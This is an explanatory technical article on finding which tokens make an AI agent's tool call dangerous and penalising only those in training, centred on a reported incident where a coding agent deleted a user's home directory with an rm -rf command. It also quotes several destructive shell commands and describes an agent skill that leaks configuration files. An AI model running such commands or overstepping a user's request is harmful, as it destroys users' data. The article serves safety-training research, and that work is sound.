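# Finding which tokens make an agent's action dangerous: attribution and counterfactual substitution

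## Background: tool calls, token penalties and one fatal argument

An AI agent is a language model connected to software that carries out what the model writes. The model writes a tool call, meaning a piece of text such as a shell command or a function name with arguments, and the software executes it. In December 2025 the coding agent Claude Code ran this one on a user's Mac:

`rm -rf tests/ patches/ plan/ ~/`

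The user had asked Claude to clean up packages in an old code repository, according to a copy of the Reddit post *Claude CLI deleted my entire home directory! Wiped my whole mac*. On 9 December, Willison (2025) quoted the command and the explanation Claude gave afterwards.

A shell is a program that reads typed commands and runs them, and `rm` is the command that removes files. The letters after the hyphen are flags, which change how a command behaves. The `r` flag makes `rm` delete each listed folder and everything inside it, and `f` makes it do so without asking for confirmation. Three of the four targets, `tests/`, `patches/` and `plan/`, are project folders that are routinely deleted in a clean-up. The fourth is the user's home directory, written as a tilde, which the shell replaces with the full path before `rm` starts. On a Mac, the home directory holds the desktop, the documents, the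 saved passwords and, in this case, the credentials with which Claude Code logged in. It is unclear why the model added this target. Docker, a company that sells sandboxes for agents, offers some guesses. One is that the model may have copied a pattern from shell scripts in its training data.

Without its last argument, the command is ordinary housekeeping. A developer who wants to train an agent not to make such calls can therefore lower the probability of the entire command, or find the part that makes it dangerous and lower only that part's probability. Wrong arguments, such as the wrong recipient for an email or the wrong account for a transfer, are the most common failure when an agent turns a reasonable plan into a tool call, according to *Taxonomy and Consistency Analysis of Safety Benchmarks for AI Agents* (2026).

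The text of a call does not always show the danger. Futurism reported that another Anthropic agent ran `rm -rf` on a folder of family photos, mistakenly assuming that the folder was separate and empty. Docker also describes a bug report in which Claude Code tried to remove a stray folder named `~` by running `rm -rf ~`. The shell expanded the tilde to the home directory; with quotation marks around the tilde, the command would have removed only the stray folder. *Agent Safety Is Action Alignment* (2026) concludes more generally that the harm in an action depends on the authority the user granted, so no function of the output alone can determine it. The paper adds that the model never sees the relevant information. That seems too strong for the December case, since the request was in the model's context and no sensible reading of it covered the whole home directory. Still, finding the dangerous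 part of a call requires the request and the state of the machine as well as the text.

### How a model writes a call

A language model processes text as tokens, such as a short word, a piece of a word or a few symbols. The model computes a raw score, called a logit, for every token in its vocabulary, based on the context (the request, the files it has read, earlier commands) and the tokens written so far. It converts the scores into probabilities, the software picks one token, and the process repeats with that token added. The model, viewed as a probability distribution over the next token, is called the policy and written $\pi_\theta$, where $\theta$ stands for the model's adjustable parameters.

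Suppose for simplicity that the command consists of six tokens: `rm`, `-rf`, `tests/`, `patches/`, `plan/` and `~/`. (Real models often split paths more finely.) The probability of the whole command $y$ in context $x$ is the product of the six probabilities, each computed after the tokens before it, so the log-probability is a sum:

$$\log \pi_\theta(y \mid x) = \sum_t \log \pi_\theta(y_t \mid x, y_{<t})$$

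Here $y_t$ is the token at position $t$ and $y_{<t}$ is everything before it. Targeted training is possible because each token contributes its own term to the sum, and a training loss can treat the terms differently.

### Two losses that push an output down

Direct preference optimization, or DPO, trains on pairs. Each pair holds a chosen output $y^+$ and a rejected output $y^-$ for the same context. Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues (2023), in *Direct Preference Optimization*, compare the model in training with a frozen reference copy, $\pi_{\text{ref}}$. Write $p_t(y)$ for the probability that the model in training gives to the token at position $t$ of output $y$, and $p^{\text{ref}}_t(y)$ for the probability that the reference copy gives to the same token. The change at that token is

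$$c_t(y) = \log p_t(y) - \log p^{\text{ref}}_t(y)$$

With equal weights on all tokens, the loss for one pair is then

$$L_{\text{DPO}} = -\log \sigma\Big(\beta \sum_t c_t(y^+) - \beta \sum_t c_t(y^-)\Big)$$

where $\sigma$ is the logistic function, which maps any number to a value between 0 and 1, and $\beta$ sets how strongly the reference holds the model back. Minimising the loss widens the gap between the two sums. The gradient raises the log-probability of the whole chosen output and lowers that of the whole rejected one, and it does so more strongly when the model currently ranks the pair the wrong way round.

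The unlikelihood loss needs no chosen output. If every token of the rejected call counts as unwanted, it reads

$$L_{\text{UL}} = -\sum_t \log\big(1 - \pi_\theta(y^-_t \mid x, y^-_{<t})\big)$$

and it shrinks as each of those tokens becomes less probable. Welleck, Kulikov and colleagues (2019), in *Neural Text Degeneration with Unlikelihood Training*, designed it to stop models from repeating themselves. When they applied it to text the model had generated, they penalised only the tokens that belonged to a repeated phrase, so the method was selective from the start. Repetition is easy to detect, though, and danger is not.

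Both losses accept a weight $w_t$, usually between 0 and 1, on each token of the rejected output:

$$L_{\text{DPO}}^{w} = -\log \sigma\Big(\beta \sum_t c_t(y^+) - \beta \sum_t w_t\, c_t(y^-)\Big)$$

$$L_{\text{UL}}^{w} = -\sum_t w_t \log\big(1 - \pi_\theta(y^-_t \mid x, y^-_{<t})\big)$$

Setting every weight to 1 gives back the originals. A mask is a set of weights that are each 0 or 1. For the December command, the obvious mask is 0 for the first five tokens and 1 for `~/`. A targeted penalty is a loss that uses weights to lower the probability of only selected tokens. A localiser is a method that supplies such weights by estimating how much each token contributes to the danger.

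Some training methods already weight the tokens of tool calls, but for a different purpose. In *ResT*, Lin, Wang and colleagues (2026) divide a model's output into regions (format tags, tool names, parameters and reasoning) and weight each region based on the model's average uncertainty there. They argue that treating all tokens alike dilutes the training signal. A 1.7-billion-parameter model trained with their method scored 16.0% on a multi-turn tool-use test, against 14.5% with uniform weights. These regions are too coarse for the present problem, because `plan/` and `~/` are both parameters and would get the same weight.

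### What an equal penalty damages

An agent needs `rm`, the flags and the project folders for legitimate work. Penalizing every token in the December command equally makes all of these less likely in that context, and the effect can spread to other commands because the same parameters produce them. The table gives the six tokens invented but plausible probabilities. Its last two columns show how strongly each loss pushes down the token's own logit when all weights are 1. This push is the token's probability $p$ for unlikelihood, and $1-p$ times a factor common to all the tokens for the rejected side of DPO.

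| Token | Probability | Log-probability | Push, unlikelihood | Push, DPO |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| `rm` | 0.90 | −0.11 | 0.90 | 0.10 |
| `-rf` | 0.90 | −0.11 | 0.90 | 0.10 |
| `tests/` | 0.80 | −0.22 | 0.80 | 0.20 |
| `patches/` | 0.80 | −0.22 | 0.80 | 0.20 |
| `plan/` | 0.80 | −0.22 | 0.80 | 0.20 |
| `~/` | 0.01 | −4.61 | 0.01 | 0.99 |

Tokens with equal weights can receive very different pushes. With unlikelihood, the fatal argument receives about 0.2% of the total push and the routine tokens receive the rest, which is close to the opposite of what the developer wants. DPO does better on these numbers, but about 45% of its push still goes to routine tokens.

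The choice of pair gives DPO a partial remedy. If the chosen output is the same command without `~/`, the first five tokens appear in both outputs after identical contexts, so their terms cancel, leaving only the endings to compare. Giving those tokens zero weight in the rejected output would undo this and start to raise the probability of `rm` and the other shared tokens, unless they also had zero weight in the chosen output. Terms cancel only up to the first difference between the outputs. If the agent had written `~/` before the project folders, the folder names would follow different contexts in the two outputs, and their terms would no longer cancel. If the chosen output is a refusal or a question to the user, no terms cancel.

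Near-identical pairs carry their own risk. In *Unintentional Unalignment*, Razin, Malladi and colleagues (2024) found that DPO can lower the probability of the chosen output along with that of the rejected one, especially when the model represents the two similarly. Training a model to prefer "No" over "Never" often made "Yes" far more likely. In a larger experiment, they trained Llama-3-8B-Instruct to refuse unsafe requests, and its refusal rate fell from 74.4% to 33.4%. They did not study tool calls, but the same worry applies. When training lowers the probability of `~/`, other tokens become more likely, and neither loss prevents `$HOME`, another way of writing the same directory, from being one of them.

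Experiments in mathematics give more direct evidence against equal penalties. Group relative policy optimization (GRPO) is a form of reinforcement learning that samples several answers to a question, scores them, and makes the better ones more likely and the worse ones less so. It applies the same push to every token of an answer. In *On the Effect of Negative Gradient in Group Relative Deep Reinforcement Optimization*, Deng, Ren and colleagues (2025) applied one GRPO update per question, resetting the model each time, and measured how the likelihood of the correct answers changed. For many questions it hardly rose, and for some it fell. The worst cases had wrong answers that were nearly right, such as a list of the primes below 30 that left out only 29. The team then reduced the penalty on tokens whose suppression would hurt the correct answers most, and a 3-billion-parameter model's average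 score on five benchmarks rose from 33.9% to 36.3%. Sparing the same number of random tokens did much less for the likelihood of correct answers, so the choice of tokens matters. Penalties are still useful. For a 1.5-billion-parameter model, removing them entirely lowered the average from 41.1% to 39.8%, while reducing them selectively raised it to 41.9%.

The same thing happens with tools. In *On Group Relative Policy Optimization Collapse in Agent Search*, Deng, Li and colleagues (2025) trained models that answer questions with a search engine. By about step 140 of training, roughly 60% of the failed runs began with a search that returned the same documents as a successful run. GRPO penalised those good searches together with the bad answers that followed. The likelihood of the first search collapsed and the model began to write nonsense. The search results also contributed to the collapse,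 because they are unlike the model's own text and make its next steps less certain.

The closest experiment to the December incident is by Kovalenko and Redchych (2026), in *Small agents should know what their tools do*. They trained a 4-billion-parameter model in a simulated office on 7,580 pairs of good and bad turns. Some of the bad turns deleted things without the user's confirmation. At first, the penalty ran to the end of the bad turn, so it also penalized the closing tag that every correct call needs. Models trained with DPO or a related loss then left 29–68% of their calls unclosed, partly for this reason and partly because of two errors in scaling the losses. In the corrected version, the unlikelihood penalty began at the first token that differed from the good turn and stopped before the ending the two turns shared.

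Even so, no penalty beat a control that only received more supervised training on good examples. On unseen shopping tools, unlikelihood training lowered task success by 20.8 percentage points. One class of penalty discouraged handling items one by one where a single batch call would do, and success at adding several items to a cart fell from 96% to 30%. DPO on whole turns reduced unconfirmed payments, cancellations and refunds from 24 to 5 in 547 tasks, but it also lowered task success by 16.6 points. *When the API Speaks the Wrong Language* (Chauhan, Butler and colleagues, 2026) reported a similar result for arguments written in the wrong language, where rewards aimed at individual arguments improved only a little on supervised training. Finding the right tokens may therefore be necessary for a targeted penalty but not enough to make it worthwhile.

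### Three questions about a token

"Which token is responsible?" can mean at least three things, and the December command gives a different answer to each.

Counterfactual substitution means replacing one token, keeping the rest the same, and checking whether the action is still dangerous. Replacing `~/` with `build/` spares the home directory. Replacing `rm` with `ls` also makes the command safe, because `ls` only lists files, and so does replacing `-rf` with a flag that does not let `rm` delete folders. Three of the six tokens therefore pass this test. But a token is decisive only if a *plausible* alternative would make the action harmless, and listing files is not a plausible way to clean up a repository. The result also depends on how much text is replaced at once. If `~` and `/` are separate tokens, deleting only the tilde leaves `/`, which is the root of the whole file system.

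Another question is whether the action would be safe if the model continued afresh from a different token. Answering this requires rollouts, which are continuations sampled from the policy after a given prefix. The result can differ in either direction from the answer to the previous question. For example, the model may still write `~/` after `build/`, so a swap that looked safe may still be dangerous. Similarly, if `rm` is replaced with `find`, a command that searches for files, and the remaining tokens are left in place, the command is malformed and does nothing. But a model free to continue could write `find ~/ -delete`, which deletes the files in the home directory.

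Training usually can't penalise `rm` or `-rf` without harming useful behaviour, even though both pass the substitution test. `~/` is a better candidate, but agents also need it for harmless commands such as `ls ~/`, so the penalty must apply only in deletion commands. The score that Deng, Ren and colleagues used on mathematics estimates how much penalising a token would hurt correct answers, but it does not measure whether the token caused the error.

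Methods that swap tokens answer the first of these questions, and methods that sample continuations answer the second. Comparing the dangerous call with a harmless version shows where the two differ, and those differences are often a good guess at the answer to all three. Scores computed from likelihoods or gradients take less compute, but any answer drawn from them needs checking case by case. All of this is harder when the danger is spread over several tokens or steps.

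Most of the evidence on these methods comes from other domains: mathematics, secure coding, unlearning (removing knowledge from a trained model) and chat safety. A wrong step in a proof and a wrong path in a shell command are both local errors in long outputs, which gives some reason to expect the results to apply to tool calls. But a tool call is short, its syntax is strict, and its harm can depend on files that don't appear in the text. Token-level labels are also scarce. *ToolSafe* (2026), for example, trains a guard model to judge each proposed call as a whole, not its individual tokens. As of December 2026, no known study directly compares localisers on labelled dangerous tool calls.

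## Comparing the dangerous action with a harmless version

The simplest localiser compares the dangerous call with a benign variant, a harmless action that differs from it as little as possible. Tokens that appear in both versions can't by themselves explain why only one is dangerous, so the developer penalises only the tokens that differ. The comparison takes almost no compute, and the main difficulty is getting a good variant.

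### Aligning two commands

Once the developer has a variant, a program lines up the two token sequences by edit distance, also known as Levenshtein distance. This is the smallest number of insertions, deletions and substitutions that turns one sequence into the other. Write $a$ for the dangerous call, $b$ for the variant, and $D(i,j)$ for the distance between the first $i$ tokens of $a$ and the first $j$ tokens of $b$. Then

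$$D(i,j) = \min\big\{D(i-1,j)+1,\;\; D(i,j-1)+1,\;\; D(i-1,j-1)+[a_i \neq b_j]\big\}$$

with $D(i,0)=i$ and $D(0,j)=j$. The bracket is 1 if the two tokens differ and 0 if they match. The three options correspond to deleting $a_i$, inserting $b_j$ and pairing the two tokens. The program fills in a table of these distances and then walks back from the last cell to see which options gave the minimum. Every token of the dangerous call that this path deletes or substitutes gets weight 1, and the rest get 0.

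Suppose the variant of the December command is the same command without its last argument, `~/`. The first five tokens match, and the alignment deletes `~/`, so the mask is 0, 0, 0, 0, 0, 1. A weighted unlikelihood loss then lowers only the probability of `~/` in that position.

The program can also build a mask for the harmless version from the tokens that the path inserts or substitutes. Here that mask is empty because the harmless command adds no tokens. DPO with both masks would lower the probability of `~/` without raising that of a replacement. The model should have stopped after `plan/`, so it makes sense to add the end-of-call token to the harmless version's mask by hand.

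### The variant decides the answer

The table shows what the same procedure marks when the variant changes.

| Harmless version | Edits | Marked in the dangerous call |
|---|---|---|
| `rm -rf tests/ patches/ plan/` | 1 | `~/` |
| `ls tests/ patches/ plan/ ~/` | 2 | `rm`, `-rf` |
| `rm -rf plan/ tests/ patches/` | 3 | `plan/`, `~/` |
| A question to the user | 6 or more | everything |

If the variant lists files instead of deleting them, the diff marks `rm -rf` and leaves the home directory unmarked. Training on that pair would discourage the agent from deleting anything during a clean-up. The diff aligns the action and the variant correctly in every row, but each variant is based on a different idea of what the agent should have done, and which idea is right depends only on the user's request. A good variant completes the legitimate part of the task, which `ls` does not.

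Choosing the variant with the fewest edits is unreliable. If the model had written out the home directory as `/Users/anna/`, in five tokens, removing it would take five edits, while turning `rm -rf` into `ls` would still take two.

### Tokens, characters and arguments

Token boundaries also affect which tokens are marked. *Instruction Tuning for Secure Code Generation* (He, Vero et al., 2024) includes a real example in which a programmer fixed a function by changing an encryption key's length from 1024 bits to 2048. If the tokeniser treats each number as one token, the diff is a single substitution. If it splits numbers into digits, two alignments tie at three edits each. One marks the digits 1, 2 and 4 of the unsafe number and the other marks only 1 and 2, so in both cases the penalty falls on scattered digits and has little to do with key length.

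Paths can cause a worse failure. When `rm -rf ~/` is compared with the harmless `rm -rf ~/old-repo/`, the comparison may mark nothing in the dangerous call, because `~/` matches the start of the safe path.

Comparing parsed arguments avoids both problems. A parser splits the command into a name, a set of flags and a list of targets. The developer compares these instead of the raw tokens and marks all the tokens of any argument that differs. `~/` and `~/old-repo/` are then different targets, the order of the folders no longer matters, and `-rf` equals `-r -f`. Many tool calls already arrive as named arguments, but shell commands need their own parser. The marks are also coarser, since they cover a whole argument even if only one character in it makes the action dangerous.

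For source code, the corresponding structure is a syntax tree, which records how the parts of a program nest. *From Code Foundation Models to Agents and Applications* (2025), a survey of AI for programming, describes comparing syntax trees as the natural next step after token-level methods, so token diffs were still the usual choice when it appeared.

### Masks for secure code

Most evidence on diff masks comes from secure coding, where a fix often changes only a line or two. *Large Language Models for Code* (He and Vechev, 2023) introduced SVEN, which left the model's weights unchanged and trained two short sequences of vectors to place before its input, one for secure code and one for insecure code. The training data were pairs of programs from before and after a security fix. One loss term trained the two sequences to behave differently on the code that the fix changed, and another kept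 the model's token probabilities close to their original values on the rest.

He and Vechev tried masks that covered the whole program, the changed lines or only the changed characters. Whole-program masks gave the worst control over security. Character masks were the most precise, but many fixes only add text, such as a function that cleans user input, which leaves no characters to mark in the unsafe program. He and Vechev therefore used character masks for the secure programs and line masks for the unsafe ones, and this combination worked best. For a 2.7-billion-parameter model, the share of secure programs rose from 59.1% to 92.3%, while the share of coding problems it solved at the first attempt fell from 14.0% to 11.7%. Tool calls have the same problem. The fix for `rm -rf ~` in the bug report only adds quotation marks, so the danger lies in a missing token, which a later section covers.

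He and colleagues' SafeCoder method combines such masks with the unlikelihood loss. It raises the probability of the marked tokens in the secure program, lowers that of the marked tokens in the insecure one, and mixes in ordinary training examples to preserve general ability. The changed code made up about 9% of the tokens. When the team removed the masks and trained on all tokens, the share of secure programs fell from 92.1% to 79.9% for one model and from 90.9% to 80.3% for another, while coding scores rose by at most a point. However, for three of four models, SafeCoder brought no clear gain on types of vulnerability absent from its training data. Similarly, an agent that has learned not to delete `~/` may still overwrite a disk.

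### Localized Preference Optimization

*Teaching an Old LLM Secure Coding* (2025) brought diff masks into preference training with a method called Localized Preference Optimization, or LPO. To build the training pairs, the researchers collected 534 known security issues from a public catalogue and the documentation of two static analysers, programs that inspect code without running it. They combined these issues with 75 Python libraries to make 10,000 prompts for OpenAI's GPT-4o. In each prompt, they asked for a vulnerable program of 20 to 50 lines, a fixed version "with minimal change", a reason for each verdict, and an instruction that either program would satisfy. They then ran the analysers on the fixed versions and had GPT-4o repair any problems the analysers found. This produced 9,987 pairs of vulnerable and fixed programs, covering 431 categories of weakness.

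To build the masks, they split both programs into tokens with the tokeniser of the model being trained, then compared them with Python's standard `difflib` module. `difflib` matches long stretches and does not guarantee the fewest edits, but it produces the same kind of marks. Tokens found only in the insecure program formed the mask $m^-$, and those found only in the secure one formed $m^+$. On average, the masks covered 15.6% of the insecure program and 26.1% of the secure one.

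Before LPO, each model learned from the secure examples to write a short security analysis followed by the code. The analysis is the same in both outputs of a pair, so its mask is 0. LPO then computes a score difference from the marked tokens alone:

$$\Delta = \frac{\beta}{|y^+|}\sum_t m^+_t \log \pi_\theta(y^+_t \mid x, y^+_{<t}) \;-\; \frac{\beta}{|y^-|}\sum_t m^-_t \log \pi_\theta(y^-_t \mid x, y^-_{<t})$$

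$$L_{\text{LPO}} = -\log \sigma(\Delta - \gamma) \;-\; \alpha \sum_t (1-m^+_t)\log \pi_\theta(y^+_t \mid x, y^+_{<t})$$

Here $|y|$ is the length of an output. The first part of the loss pushes $\Delta$ towards and beyond a margin $\gamma$. It follows SimPO, a relative of DPO that needs no reference model. The second part is a regulariser, which limits side effects by training the model in the ordinary way on every *unmarked* token of the secure output, with a weight $\alpha$ of 0.05.

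Without the regulariser, the models began to write incoherent or unparseable code. The masked loss does not penalise damage to the rest of the program, and an analyser may report no issues in a program it can't parse. The table shows results for StarCoder2-7B, an open coding model. The first column of figures is the share of valid programs with at least one security issue on one test, and the second is the share of ordinary coding problems solved at the first attempt.

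| Training | Insecure programs | Problems solved |
|---|---|---|
| None | 56.3% | 33.2% |
| Fine-tuning on secure examples | 31.6% | 38.2% |
| DPO, no masks | 31.8% | 38.4% |
| SimPO, no masks | 32.0% | 38.3% |
| LPO without the regulariser | 8.0% | 27.4% |
| LPO | 11.4% | 38.9% |

The regulariser restored 11.5 points of coding ability but reduced security by 3.4 points. The true reduction may be smaller, because the insecurity figures leave out programs that the analysers could not process.

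The run without the regulariser gives a better idea of what the masks contribute than the full LPO run, because it used the same $\beta$ and $\gamma$ as SimPO. The full LPO run used five times SimPO's $\beta$, so its lead over SimPO reflects several changes at once. Without the regulariser, the masks cut insecure programs from SimPO's 32.0% to 8.0%, but the share of problems solved also fell by 10.9 percentage points, so the masks and regulariser should be used together.

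LPO had the lowest insecurity rate in 15 of 16 combinations of four models and four security tests, but it didn't always preserve coding ability well. Mistral-7B solved 28.7% of problems after LPO, compared with 37.1% after fine-tuning alone. LPO also generalised to categories of weakness missing from its training data. When the researchers removed every category that appeared in two of the tests, StarCoder2's insecurity rate on one of those tests rose only from 11.4% to 16.6%.

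An analyser can pass a program that does not parse, and a developer who penalises tool calls should expect the same failure. A malformed call does nothing, so a simulator would rate it harmless. The unclosed calls that Kovalenko and Redchych found had a different cause, but they show how easily a penalty can damage a call's format. Any test of a targeted penalty should count malformed calls as failures.

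Wang, Das and colleagues (2026), in *Functional and Secure Code Generation with Task Vectors*, studied how LPO changes a model's weights. They trained one copy of each of six models towards secure code and another towards insecure code, then compared the two changes in weights. The changes pointed in largely opposite directions for four models with LPO and were nearly unrelated for the other two. They pointed in similar directions for all six models with plain fine-tuning or SafeCoder. This suggests that LPO teaches the contrast between the versions more than it teaches coding in general. The masks may not be the reason, since SafeCoder also uses them and the comparison did not include a preference loss without masks.

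*Learning to Generate Secure Code via Token-Level Rewards* (2026) states that vulnerabilities rarely come from a single token and mostly come from structural errors such as missing checks, which is an argument against penalising locally at all. Its method rewards secure tokens one by one but penalises an insecure program as a whole. Penalising the whole program is reasonable when a check is missing, but for an extra argument like `~/` it would bring back the damage to routine tokens described earlier.

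### How strongly to penalise each difference

A diff shows which tokens changed but gives them all equal weight. Two studies of chat, question answering and mathematics differ on what to do next.

Guo, Zhao and colleagues (2023), in *Beyond Imitation*, presented FIGA, which uses edit distance to turn a revision into token-level rewards. They had ChatGPT make minor corrections to weak answers from a 7-billion-parameter model. FIGA raises the probability of tokens ChatGPT added or substituted, and lowers, at half the strength, the probability of tokens it removed or replaced. It ignores the rest. The model's average score was 31.7 before training and 34.2 after training without the penalty. When they penalised every removed or replaced token, the score fell to 28.1. When they penalised only those to which the model gave a probability above about 55%, it was 34.9, so even the best version of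 the penalty added only 0.7 points.

At the invented probability of 1%, FIGA would not penalise `~/` at all. However, FIGA may need its filter for improbable tokens mainly because of the loss it uses. It minimises the log-probability directly, which has no lower limit, and the push on a token grows stronger as the token becomes less probable. The unlikelihood loss doesn't have this problem, because its push weakens as the token becomes less probable.

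Jiang, Huang and colleagues (2024), in *Bridging and Modeling Correlations in Pairwise Data for Direct Preference Optimization*, chose the opposite rule. They trained with DPO and gave each differing token a weight of $1 + \min(1/p, \delta)$, where $p$ is the token's current probability and $\delta$ is a cap. Other tokens kept a weight of 1. They chose this rule because the first token of a wrong passage in a rejected answer was usually improbable, while the tokens after it followed naturally from it and so were much more probable.

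This pattern probably holds for tool calls as well. If `~` and `/` are separate tokens, the model makes its mistake at the tilde, and the slash only completes the path. FIGA's filter would tend to penalise the slash but not the tilde. Giving extra weight to the first differing token seems better for an agent, although neither team tested it on tool calls.

### Where harmless versions come from

SVEN and SafeCoder relied on natural fixes, which programmers had made to their own code. Such fixes are realistic but scarce. For SafeCoder, He and colleagues searched 145 million code changes on GitHub, a site where programmers share code. Keyword filters reduced these to 150,000, an analyser confirmed 1,211 samples as security fixes, and 465 remained after cleaning. For agents, the closest equivalent would be commands that a user corrected before approving them.

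A model can generate any number of pairs by rewriting, as in LPO and FIGA. Starting from the bad version keeps the two versions similar. In FIGA's data, ChatGPT's corrected answers were about 39 edits away from the originals, compared with about 76 for independently written good answers. Jiang and colleagues got notably worse results when they had a model spoil good answers instead of repairing bad ones, which is a reason for developers to repair real dangerous calls rather than invent dangerous versions of safe ones.

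The strictest kind of rewrite only removes text. *Practice Makes Unsafe* (Mao, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) applies it to agent skills, which are procedures an agent saves after one task and reuses in later ones. In one example, a user asks an agent to set up a script that sends local configuration files, which may hold passwords, to an outside address. The agent saves this as a skill and later repeats the leak for someone who only wanted a standard setup.

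The SafeEvolve system checks each new skill in two steps. A critic model rates the skill's risk and marks the unsafe passages. A second model, the deleter, may delete those passages or narrow a rule that is too broad, but it may not add text. SafeEvolve keeps the repair only if the skill still loads and the critic rates it less risky than before. Other parts of the system rank skills by risk and retire those that have led to harm.

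In tests on the agent OpenClaw, harm in later innocent tasks fell from 21.3% to 4.0%, but the agent's completion rate on those tasks also fell, from 53.3% to 40.7%. The deleter accounted for only part of each drop, since harm was 7.3% and completion 44.7% without it. A modified version instructed the deleter to preserve the useful workflow and accepted a repair only if harmless tasks still worked when rerun. With these changes, completion was 52.0% and harm 5.3%.

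SafeEvolve edits saved text and does not train the model, but the deleted passages are exactly the ones a mask should select. Deletion adds no text, so it can't introduce differences of style. However, some repairs, such as supplying the missing quotation marks, consist only of additions, and deletion can't make them.

### What the diff gets wrong

Cosmetic differences are the most common problem, because a diff marks every change whether or not it affects safety. In the third row of the earlier table, the diff marks `plan/` only because the variant lists the folders in a different order. Natural fixes contain many such differences. In one dataset, He and Vechev found a change labelled as a security fix because its description contained the words "path" and "fix", although it only altered a directory name. Other changes combined a real fix with general tidying. The two researchers checked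 the data by hand and kept 803 pairs. Training on these pairs produced code that was more secure and worked better than training on 15,207 unchecked pairs did.

Sometimes the harmless version differs from the dangerous one by several meaningful edits, and the diff can't show which edit removed the danger. In an example from LPO's training data, the insecure program downloads a web page over an outdated encryption protocol and doesn't verify the site's certificate. The secure version fixes both problems, but it also adds a time limit and error handling. Training with the masks rewards those additions as if they had fixed the vulnerabilities. A developer can separate the effects of these edits by undoing them one at a time and having a monitor score each result.

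Finally, the version meant to be harmless may still be dangerous. The analysers found security issues in 37.4% of the "secure" programs that GPT-4o first wrote for LPO. One round of repair reduced this to 12.7%. StarCoder2 had an insecurity rate of 30.7% after training on the unrepaired data and 11.4% after training on the repaired data. Dropping the remaining faulty pairs changed almost nothing, so the method tolerates some bad variants. Two further rounds of repair made the results slightly worse, because GPT-4o began to add unnatural layers of protection.

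A bad variant of a shell command can be hard to spot. If a model rewrites `~/` as `$HOME`, the diff correctly marks `~/`, but training then raises the probability of another command that deletes the home directory.

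## Replacing tokens and asking a monitor or simulator

Counterfactual substitution replaces tokens in a call while holding the others fixed, and needs only a judge to check whether the call is still dangerous after each swap. Unlike a diff, it doesn't need a harmless version of the call for comparison, so it avoids the misleading results that a badly chosen version produces. The judge can be a monitor, which is a model or program that scores a call without executing it, or a simulator, which predicts what the call would do. Some simulators run the call in a sandbox, an isolated copy of the machine, and others use a language model to predict the result.

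### One token at a time

Write $d(y)$ for the danger score, between 0 and 1, that the judge gives to call $y$ in light of the user's request, and $y_{t \to v}$ for the same call with token $v$ at position $t$. The procedure is:

1. Score the original call.
2. At position $t$, list the most probable alternatives to the original token according to the policy.
3. Score the call with each alternative and record the drop, $d(y) - d(y_{t \to v})$.
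4. Combine the drops into one number for the position, then move to the next.

The table shows this for the December command, with two replacements per token. All the scores are invented. The original command scores 0.95.

| Token | First replacement (score) | Second replacement (score) | Largest drop | Average drop |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| `rm` | `ls` (0.05) | `cp` (0.35) | 0.90 | 0.75 |
| `-rf` | `-f` (0.05) | `-r` (0.95) | 0.90 | 0.45 |
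| `tests/` | `build/` (0.95) | `dist/` (0.95) | 0 | 0 |
| `patches/` | `build/` (0.95) | `dist/` (0.95) | 0 | 0 |
| `plan/` | `build/` (0.95) | `dist/` (0.95) | 0 | 0 |
| `~/` | `build/` (0.05) | `$HOME` (0.95) | 0.90 | 0.45 |

(With `cp`, the command copies the project folders into the home directory, where they may overwrite other files.) The method correctly finds that the three project folders aren't what makes the command dangerous, but neither the largest drop nor the average drop identifies `~/` as the most dangerous token. The largest drop is the same for three tokens. The average ranks `rm` first, because the replacement `$HOME` is equivalent to `~/` and so halves its score.

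Neither summary considers how plausible the replacements are. Weighting each drop by the policy's own probabilities does:

$$s_t = \sum_v \pi_\theta(v \mid x, y_{<t})\,\big[d(y) - d(y_{t \to v})\big]$$

This is the expected drop in danger if the policy drew that one token again. Suppose that after `plan/` the policy ends the call with probability 0.80 and writes `build/` with probability 0.10, and that either choice lowers the danger score to 0.05. These two alternatives alone give `~/` an attribution score of 0.81. The policy writes `rm` with probability 0.90, so the alternatives to `rm` have a total probability of 0.10 and its attribution score can't exceed 0.095. The same limit holds for `-rf`.

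The weighting fails for habitual mistakes. If the policy wrote `~/` with probability 0.95, the score of `~/` would be close to zero however dangerous the token was. Dividing $s_t$ by the total probability of the alternatives corrects this, but it also removes the limit on `rm`. Drawing the alternatives from a different model is probably better for habitual mistakes.

Testing a call with 30 positions and 8 alternatives at each takes 240 judgements, plus one for the original. In *AgentTrust*, Yang (2026) timed several monitors on tool calls. The median time per call was 1.72 milliseconds for a rule-based monitor and 1,345 milliseconds for DeepSeek-V3, a general language model. Run one after another, 240 judgements would take 0.4 seconds with the rule-based monitor and over five minutes with DeepSeek-V3.

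### Searching in groups

Delta debugging reduces the number of judgements by testing many tokens at once. It comes from software testing, where engineers use it to find the part of an input that crashes a program. The standard algorithm, ddmin, is due to Hildebrandt and Zeller (2000), in *Simplifying Failure-Inducing Input*. It deletes tokens instead of replacing them and looks for a small remainder that is still dangerous:

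1. Split the call into $n = 2$ parts and test each part alone. If one is dangerous, discard the rest and start again with that part.
2. Otherwise, test what remains when each part is removed. If a remainder is dangerous, keep it and continue with $n - 1$ parts, or 2 if that is larger.
3. Otherwise, double $n$, up to one part per token, and repeat. Stop when the parts are single tokens and no test finds danger.

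On the December command, the search goes as follows.

| Parts | Candidates | Result |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | `rm -rf tests/` and `patches/ plan/ ~/` | Neither touches the home directory |
| 4 | Each part alone | No danger |
| 4 | `rm -rf plan/ ~/` | Dangerous, so `tests/` and `patches/` go |
| 3 | `rm -rf ~/` | Dangerous, so `plan/` goes |
| 3 | Every shorter version | No danger, so the search stops |

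This takes 14 different tests. Deleting each of the six tokens in turn would have identified the same three with six tests, so ddmin is a poor choice for short calls. For $n$ tokens, ddmin needs at most $n^2 + 3n$ tests. If a single token is dangerous both by itself and with any combination of the others, the limit is $2\log_2 n$. For 30 tokens, these limits are 990 and about 10. In Hildebrandt and Zeller's case study, the Mozilla browser crashed after 95 user actions on a web page of 896 lines. Their program reduced the actions to 3 and the page to one line in 139 test runs.

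The best case rarely applies to a tool call, since `~/` alone is not a command. The result also contains `rm` and `-rf`, which training should not target. Both problems shrink if the search starts from a harmless version. Hildebrandt and Zeller define ddmin over *changes* to a harmless starting input, which can be any edits. If the starting input is the clean-up command without `~/`, and the changes are the edits that a diff finds, then ddmin returns only the edits that matter, so this is a good way to remove cosmetic differences.

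The result of ddmin is 1-minimal, meaning it is dangerous but removing any single token makes it harmless. A smaller dangerous command may still exist. For example, if each quotation mark in `rm -rf "$HOME"` is a token, removing one leaves an unfinished string that the shell won't run. ddmin therefore keeps both marks, although the command would be just as dangerous without them.

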